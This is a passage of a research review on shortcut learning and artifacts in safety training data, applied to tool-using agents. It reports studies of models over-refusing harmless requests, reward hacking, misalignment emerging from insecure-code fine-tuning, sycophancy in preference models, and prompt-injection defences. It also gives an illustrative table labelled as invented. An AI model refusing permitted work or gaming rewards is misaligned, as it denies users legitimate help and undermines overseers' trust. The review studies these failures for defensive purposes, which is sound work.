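Methods without shortcut labels still work when their assumptions fit the data, for example when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. The extra information can also be modest. Lin and colleagues' own method uses facts recorded alongside each example, such as its date or location, to infer environments in which the shortcut's reliability differs.

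### Can balancing the data work?

An alternative is to build training data in which no shortcut predicts the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a demanding standard for this in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label on its own. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader has to consider context. They count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

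They also show why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose annotators reject a share *r* of the examples that pair a word with an unexpected label. With two labels, the word then appears with its expected label in 1 / (2 − r) of cases, or 67% if *r* is one half. Collecting more data the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance and only makes it easier to detect.

Under strong assumptions, editing existing examples can reduce the imbalance between words and labels if the edits change the correct label about half the time. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the imbalance disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as imbalanced as the originals. This is to be expected, because a word left in place by such an edit ends up with the opposite label,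 which reverses the correlation.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. They give a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but also the evidence that "not" reverses "good". Balancing ever longer combinations, up to the length of the longest text, would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether some level in between removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

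Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, since people rely on likely defaults when a text leaves something out. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift, and a model that had never learned this would understand less. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, but argue against expecting it to remove all of them.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) questions the standard itself. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with another dish would not change the sentiment. A negation may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so predict nothing alone, but adding one reverses the meaning. Correlation therefore can't show which features a model should ignore. Deciding that requires knowledge of the task, which is consistent with Lin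 and colleagues' result.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing can stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature, such as a director's name in a film review. With negation or word overlap, the effect of balancing also depends on which sentence constructions the training data contains. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, correctly classified 93.6% of MNLI's non-entailed examples with high overlap, but only 56.2% of the non-entailed examples in HANS. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some errors that people attribute to the overlap shortcut may come from unfamiliar grammar.

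Balancing does work in simple cases. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in images with a band of red or blue noise at the top. The table shows results on test images where the added features no longer predict the label.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
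| Colour predicts the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced for colour | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced for colour, with a second shortcut | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the digit's label also affects the colour | 67.2% | 0.0% |

When colour was the only shortcut, balancing worked, and a classifier could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation. The second shortcut was a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and the network still used it after colour was balanced. In the last case, the label partly determined the colour, so balancing could not separate them.

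For that last case, they recommend a training penalty that makes predictions independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. They also prove that balancing the data first can interfere with such penalties, so combining two debiasing methods may work less well than using one.

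## What follows for correcting artifacts in agent safety data?

Correcting one artifact in an agent's safety data could leave the agent making more errors tied to another, so developers should check for both kinds of error after a correction. Experiments on chat models, safety classifiers and preference models support this advice, but none involved an agent that uses tools, so extending it to agents is an inference.

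An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as an email client or a payment service. Its safety training data may contain generated scenarios, action traces and labels. A scenario gives the user's request and the agent's surroundings, such as its files and messages. An action trace records the agent's tool calls and their results. The label gives the right decision, usually to refuse or to proceed. The core feature is whether the action would cause harm or go beyond what the user has authorised.

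The next table lists some artifacts that such data could contain. They are illustrations, not documented cases.

| Possible artifact | How it could arise | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a payment tool | Most of the harmful scenarios are about fraud | The agent refuses to pay a genuine invoice |
| Scenario length | The generator adds more background to harmful scenarios | The agent carries out a harmful request because the scenario is short |
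| Generator's phrasing | One model writes the harmful scenarios and another writes the harmless ones | The agent misses harm that someone describes in other words |

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect the data. Payments may carry more risk than calendar entries in practice, so an agent has some reason to check them more carefully, although the tool's name alone shouldn't settle the decision. The generator's phrasing predicts harm only inside the dataset, so the agent should ignore it. A correction that made the agent ignore both the tool and the phrasing would remove useful information about risk along with the artifact.

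### Artifacts in safety data for language models

Safety guards are classifiers that check another model's prompts and responses for harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found an artifact in two datasets that developers use to train them. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers often use different models to write the responses for each label, with safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, writing the unharmful ones.

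Guards trained on these datasets often judged harmful responses safe when the responses included refusal wording. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses made this mistake much less often, though they differed from the other guards in additional ways.

To correct the problem, Feng and colleagues switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's internal components. Averaged over seven guards, the share of harmful responses that refusal wording caused a guard to miss fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test set and from 20.4% to 4.1% on another. They tuned the correction with the wording in one part of the response, but it also worked when the wording was elsewhere. The F1 score for detecting harm fell by 0.3 points on the first test set and rose by 2.5 on the second. Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal, and the share of genuine refusals they recognised fell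 only from 98.9% to 96.9%. These checks are a good model for testing other corrections, but they cover only the refusal-wording shortcut.

Within each family of guards, the smaller models generally relied on this shortcut more. But in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of models that learn from examples in their prompt and found that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts, and sometimes more.

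Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because harmful training requests contain a lot of harmless wording. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes "create a video" and "Can you help me". If the training data always pairs such requests with refusals, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests with the same wording.

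One experiment removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept everything else. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these modified requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. When harmless examples were added and given 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. It refused fewer when GPT-4o reworded the requests to be less like the originals, down to 45.4% for the loosest rewording.

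Their correction uses these cleaned-up requests to generate harmless training examples with helpful answers. The next table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Both models lack their usual safety training. The last two columns are averages over five harmless and three harmful test sets.

| Model | Harmless training data | Maths problems refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
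|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No safety training | 0.0% | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 | General instructions | 95.8% | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | Matched examples | 1.0% | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | No safety training | 0.0% | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | General instructions | 30.4% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Matched examples | 0.0% | 28.5% | 3.2% |

With general instructions as the harmless data, the Llama model refused almost every school maths problem. The matched examples nearly eliminated that error, so the harmless data's similarity to the harmful data mattered more than its quantity. But the models then failed to refuse about 3 to 4 more harmful requests per hundred, and they still refused 59% and 75% of requests on their worst harmless test sets. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so these rates are approximate.

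The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in safety-training responses can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings don't explicitly refuse anything.

The closest evidence to agents comes from defences against prompt injection, where text a model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to override its task. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences that fine-tune a model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. Each test prompt contained two unrelated, harmless questions. With questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the undefended Llama 3 and Mistral models refused the second question 2–4% of the time. The defended models refused it 34–90% of the time, but refused the first question at most 6% of the time.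 They had apparently learned to treat the later part of a prompt as an attack.

The evidence for two other shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues report that words common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to about 50 points, but the largest increases were in stand-alone filters. The fine-tuned models' refusal rates on prompts with such words were at most 12.4 points higher than the undefended model's. Li and colleagues also attribute lower accuracy on reasoning questions to unfamiliar topics, but five of the six average accuracies they give as evidence match those from the two-question prompts. On those prompts, the defended models did badly mainly on the second question, so the question's position could explain most of the drop.

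### What happened after a correction

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) corrected one shortcut and then found another. They trained a Llama 3 model to follow instructions in the system prompt, which a developer writes, and to treat the user's text only as data. The model had partly learned to tell the two apart by the type of task. If the user's text asked for a grammar check, a task like those in the model's training instructions, the model might do it even though the system prompt asked for something else.

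Wang and colleagues added training examples with the system and user text swapped, so that the type of task no longer showed which text to follow. The model's scores on four sets of adversarial inputs rose from 33–90% to 72–96%.

Wang and colleagues then put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction, and in one test accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The model prioritized text near the start of the prompt and treated the rest of the system prompt much like the user's text. Training examples with extra opening sentences also reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that new shortcuts will probably keep appearing.

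Good scores after the first correction, even on adversarial inputs, had not revealed the second shortcut. The results don't prove that the first correction caused this shortcut, because its strength before the correction was not reported.

They also tried to make the real difference between the two roles easier to learn by leaving a large gap between the system and user text in the numbers that mark each word's position for the model. With the original training data, this raised the Llama model's score on one test set from 33% to 62%, but lowered it on another from 90% to 85%. For agents, a similar approach might clearly mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, though that would need its own tests.

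Corrections can also go too far, as in preference models, which developers use to train other models by scoring answers on how much people are likely to prefer them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that preference models may overvalue: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In a sample of the training data, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure.

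For each feature, the researchers rewrote some of the rejected answers to add more of that feature, then trained the model to prefer the original chosen answers. They measured how often the model disagreed with the majority of three people about pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average disagreement still fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

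Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection. The original models preferred structured answers about as much as people did and sycophantic answers less than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. The models did not shift their reliance from one feature to another, and with 100 human-judged pairs per feature, each increase amounts to four or five pairs per model. Developers should therefore check that a model overuses an artifact before correcting it, rather than relying on an imbalance in the training data.

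Sometimes a correction works on standard tests but fails on inputs that resemble the original training data. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. One remedy is to mix in good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the same questions came with formatting instructions that resembled the code examples.

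Dubiński and colleagues found similar effects when they trained on good examples after the bad ones, and when they used inoculation prompts. An inoculation prompt is an instruction, added to bad training examples, that asks for the bad behaviour or says it is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to do it unprompted. Anthropic has used this method in training its models. Dubiński and colleagues still see benefits in all three remedies, which often removed misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduced it on the others.

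Adding good examples can strengthen a link between bad behaviour and a marker in the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. These examples carried an inoculation prompt. After training on them alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they instead replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, misalignment was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but only 4.5% under the ordinary one. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs, each measured when misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest.

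Their explanation is that the reward-hacking examples always combine the same kind of task with the same prompt, so training can link the behaviour to either. Honest answers to similar tasks show that the task isn't responsible for the behaviour, so training links it to the prompt. Unrelated data provides less of this contrast. When they used maths problems instead, the rate was 6.0%.

Matched data helped in Xue and colleagues' experiments but did harm in Clarke and colleagues', probably because the two kinds of example had different things in common. Xue and colleagues' harmless requests contained the same incidental wording as the harmful ones, so that wording no longer predicted a refusal. Clarke and colleagues' honest examples matched the task but lacked the marker, which made the marker more informative. For agents, this suggests that harmless scenarios should have the same tool names,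 lengths and templates as the harmful ones.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify where data came from. They have not tested this on real training data, but in a related experiment where the marker was a user's name, removing the names eliminated the effect in all nine settings. They also warn that checking part of a dataset alone can miss effects that appear only when that part is combined with the rest.

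### How far does this apply to agents?

These experiments measured classifications, preferences and text answers, and most used small models. An agent's decisions also depend on earlier steps. If it refuses halfway through a task, it may leave files or payments in a worse state than if it had never started. A long trace contains more features that might predict the label, such as the number or order of tool calls. Both differences make artifacts a plausible problem for agents, but they don't show how common or serious it is.

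The studies also give little direct evidence that reliance moves from one artifact to another in safety training. Wang and colleagues found a second shortcut but did not measure it before the correction, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found overcorrection. The strongest evidence for a shift comes from the language and image experiments in earlier sections. Agent developers should test for a shift but not assume that it will happen.

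### A test for a correction

One way to test for this is a table with a row for each correction and a column for each test set, like the one Liu and colleagues made for language inference. Such a test could have seven steps:

1. List the suspected artifacts. Train a simple classifier on each one alone, such as the tool names or the length, to see how well it predicts the label. Include some artifacts that no correction targets.
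2. For each important pair of artifacts, build four groups of scenarios in which neither artifact misleads, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. Each group needs harmful and harmless scenarios.
3. Build an artifact-reversed set, in which each artifact usually points to the wrong decision, and compare the results with those on ordinary data. An agent that does better on the reversed set may have learned to answer against the artifacts.
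4. Measure how many ordinary, harmless tasks the agent wrongly refuses and how many it completes. An agent can avoid refusing and still fail the task.
5. Test on scenarios from another generator, and on some written by people.
6. Choose all settings on separate validation data that also covers the untargeted artifacts. Tuning on the test sets made several visual question answering methods look better than they were.
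7. Train each version with several random seeds, and report the variation.

Ten artifacts make 45 pairs, so a developer may have to choose which ones to check. It makes sense to start with features that are common among the exceptions to the targeted artifact, because reweighting can strengthen those features.

The table below gives an invented example in which a payment tool and a long scenario both predict harm in the training data. The second and third rows show results after reweighting the examples to reduce reliance on the tool's name, and the last row shows results after changing both tool names and lengths in the training scenarios. The first four columns of figures show wrong decisions, averaged over five seeds.

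| Correction (invented figures) | Neither misleads | Only tool name misleads | Only length misleads | Both mislead | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Wrong decisions, other generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 18% | 11% | 46% | 6% | 84% | 21% |
| Mild reweighting | 5% | 7% | 19% | 27% | 9% | 80% | 20% |
| Strong reweighting | 12% | 4% | 31% | 18% | 14% | 73% | 24% |
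| Changing both | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 5% | 83% | 13% |

Mild reweighting reduces errors on the targeted artifact from 18% to 7% but increases those on length from 11% to 19%. The four groups help to show why. The average effect of length (the increase in errors when it becomes misleading), calculated as for UrbanCars, hardly changes:

before: ((11 − 3) + (46 − 18)) / 2 = 18 points

after: ((19 − 5) + (27 − 7)) / 2 = 17 points

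The agent relies on length about as much as before, but the tool's name no longer helps it. Changing the lengths as well would address this reliance on length, and the last row shows a possible successful result.

Strong reweighting has the lowest error rate on the targeted artifact, 4%, but it has reversed the shortcut. The same calculation for the tool's name gives ((4 − 12) + (18 − 31)) / 2 = −10.5 points, so the agent makes fewer errors when the name is misleading. A developer who looked only at the target column would choose this version, although it refuses more than twice as many harmless tasks as the original.

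Whether mild reweighting is better than no correction depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs and how much harm each kind of error does. It cuts errors in the worst group from 46% to 27%, but makes the agent refuse more harmless tasks. Approving a harmful payment may be much worse than refusing a genuine one, so a table of real results should report the two kinds of error separately.

As with HANS, a generated test set can be less informative than its size suggests. With 400 independent scenarios and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 points. If the set instead has 40 base scenarios with ten close variants each, and the agent treats all variants of a scenario alike, the standard error is 4.7 points. Reducing it requires more base scenarios rather than more variants of each.

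### The audited certificate

A table of test results describes errors on particular samples. Alavi also proves an upper bound on a model's error after certain edits (Theorem 6), which the paper calls an audited certificate. Unlike the paper's linear theory, this bound applies to any kind of model.

If an edit leaves the correct decision unchanged, a model can be wrong on the edited input only if it was wrong on the original or the edit changed its answer. Its error rate on edited inputs is therefore at most its error rate on the originals plus the share of answers that the edits change.

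In practice, some edits also change the correct decision. An automatic validator tries to reject these, and people audit a random sample of the edits it accepts to estimate how many bad ones remain. With a chosen confidence of 1 − α, the certificate is

error ≤ e + ε₁ + max over t of (c_t + ε₂) / (1 − d_t)

The terms are as follows:

- *e* is the measured error on *n* unedited, labelled examples.
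- c_t is the share of *m* accepted edits of type *t* that change the model's answer.
- d_t is an upper limit, from the audit, on the share of accepted edits of that type that are bad.
- ε₁ = √(ln(3/α) / 2n) and ε₂ = √(ln(3τ/α) / 2m) allow for sampling error, where τ is the number of edit types.

Dividing by 1 − d_t corrects for bad edits. These edits may happen to leave the model's answer unchanged, which can make the model look more stable than it is on valid edits.

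Suppose that a developer tests an agent's refuse-or-proceed decisions with two types of edit, one that changes the tool's name and one that changes the scenario's length. The agent is wrong on 3% of 5,000 unedited scenarios. Changing the tool's name alters 2% of its decisions and changing the length alters 4%, with 5,000 accepted edits of each type. People audit 200 edits of each type and find no bad ones, which at 95% overall confidence gives an upper limit of 2.4%. The bound is then

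0.03 + 0.020 + (0.04 + 0.022) / (1 − 0.024) = 0.114

The agent's error is therefore at most 11.4% on any mixture of unedited scenarios and scenarios with one valid edit. With 500 unedited scenarios and 500 edits of each type, the bound would be about 21%.

In Alavi's experiment with birds, backgrounds and watermarks, the measured error stayed within the certified bound in all 20 cases, but the bounds were loose. They ranged from 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors ranged from 1.6% to 1.8%. On the cat and dog pictures, the average bound was 40% and the average measured error was 27%.

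The audit also helps during training. When Alavi skipped it on the bird images, edits that showed the wrong kind of bird got into the training data, and worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

The certificate assumes that the developer did not use the test examples to train the model or choose the edits, that the auditors make no mistakes, and that the scenarios with accepted, valid edits are typical of all scenarios. If the validator rejected most edits to long traces, for example, the certificate would provide little evidence about long traces.

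Even when the assumptions hold, the certificate leaves out several important risks:

- **Artifacts without an edit.** If nobody thought to vary the generator's phrasing, the bound doesn't cover it.
- **Combinations of edits.** The bound covers one edit at a time. An agent might keep its decision when either the tool's name or the length changes but reverse it when both do. Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts had the same problem.
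- **Cases where the artifact always misleads.** A random edit may leave the artifact pointing to the right decision. If it does so half the time, an error rate of 5% over all edited scenarios could mean 10% in the half where it misleads.
- **Different kinds of error.** The bound combines missed harm with wrongful refusal. If only 1% of scenarios were harmful, an agent that never refused would have an error rate of just 1%. A developer could calculate a separate bound for harmful scenarios, but would need enough of them to keep the sampling terms small.

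Replacing a tool's name in a recorded action trace shows how the agent would decide at that point, but not what it would do next or what the replacement tool would return. The certificate therefore suits a single refuse-or-proceed decision much better than a whole task. To use it for whole tasks, a developer would have to rerun the agent in each edited environment and judge the final outcome. Alavi tested the certificate only in simulations and on images.
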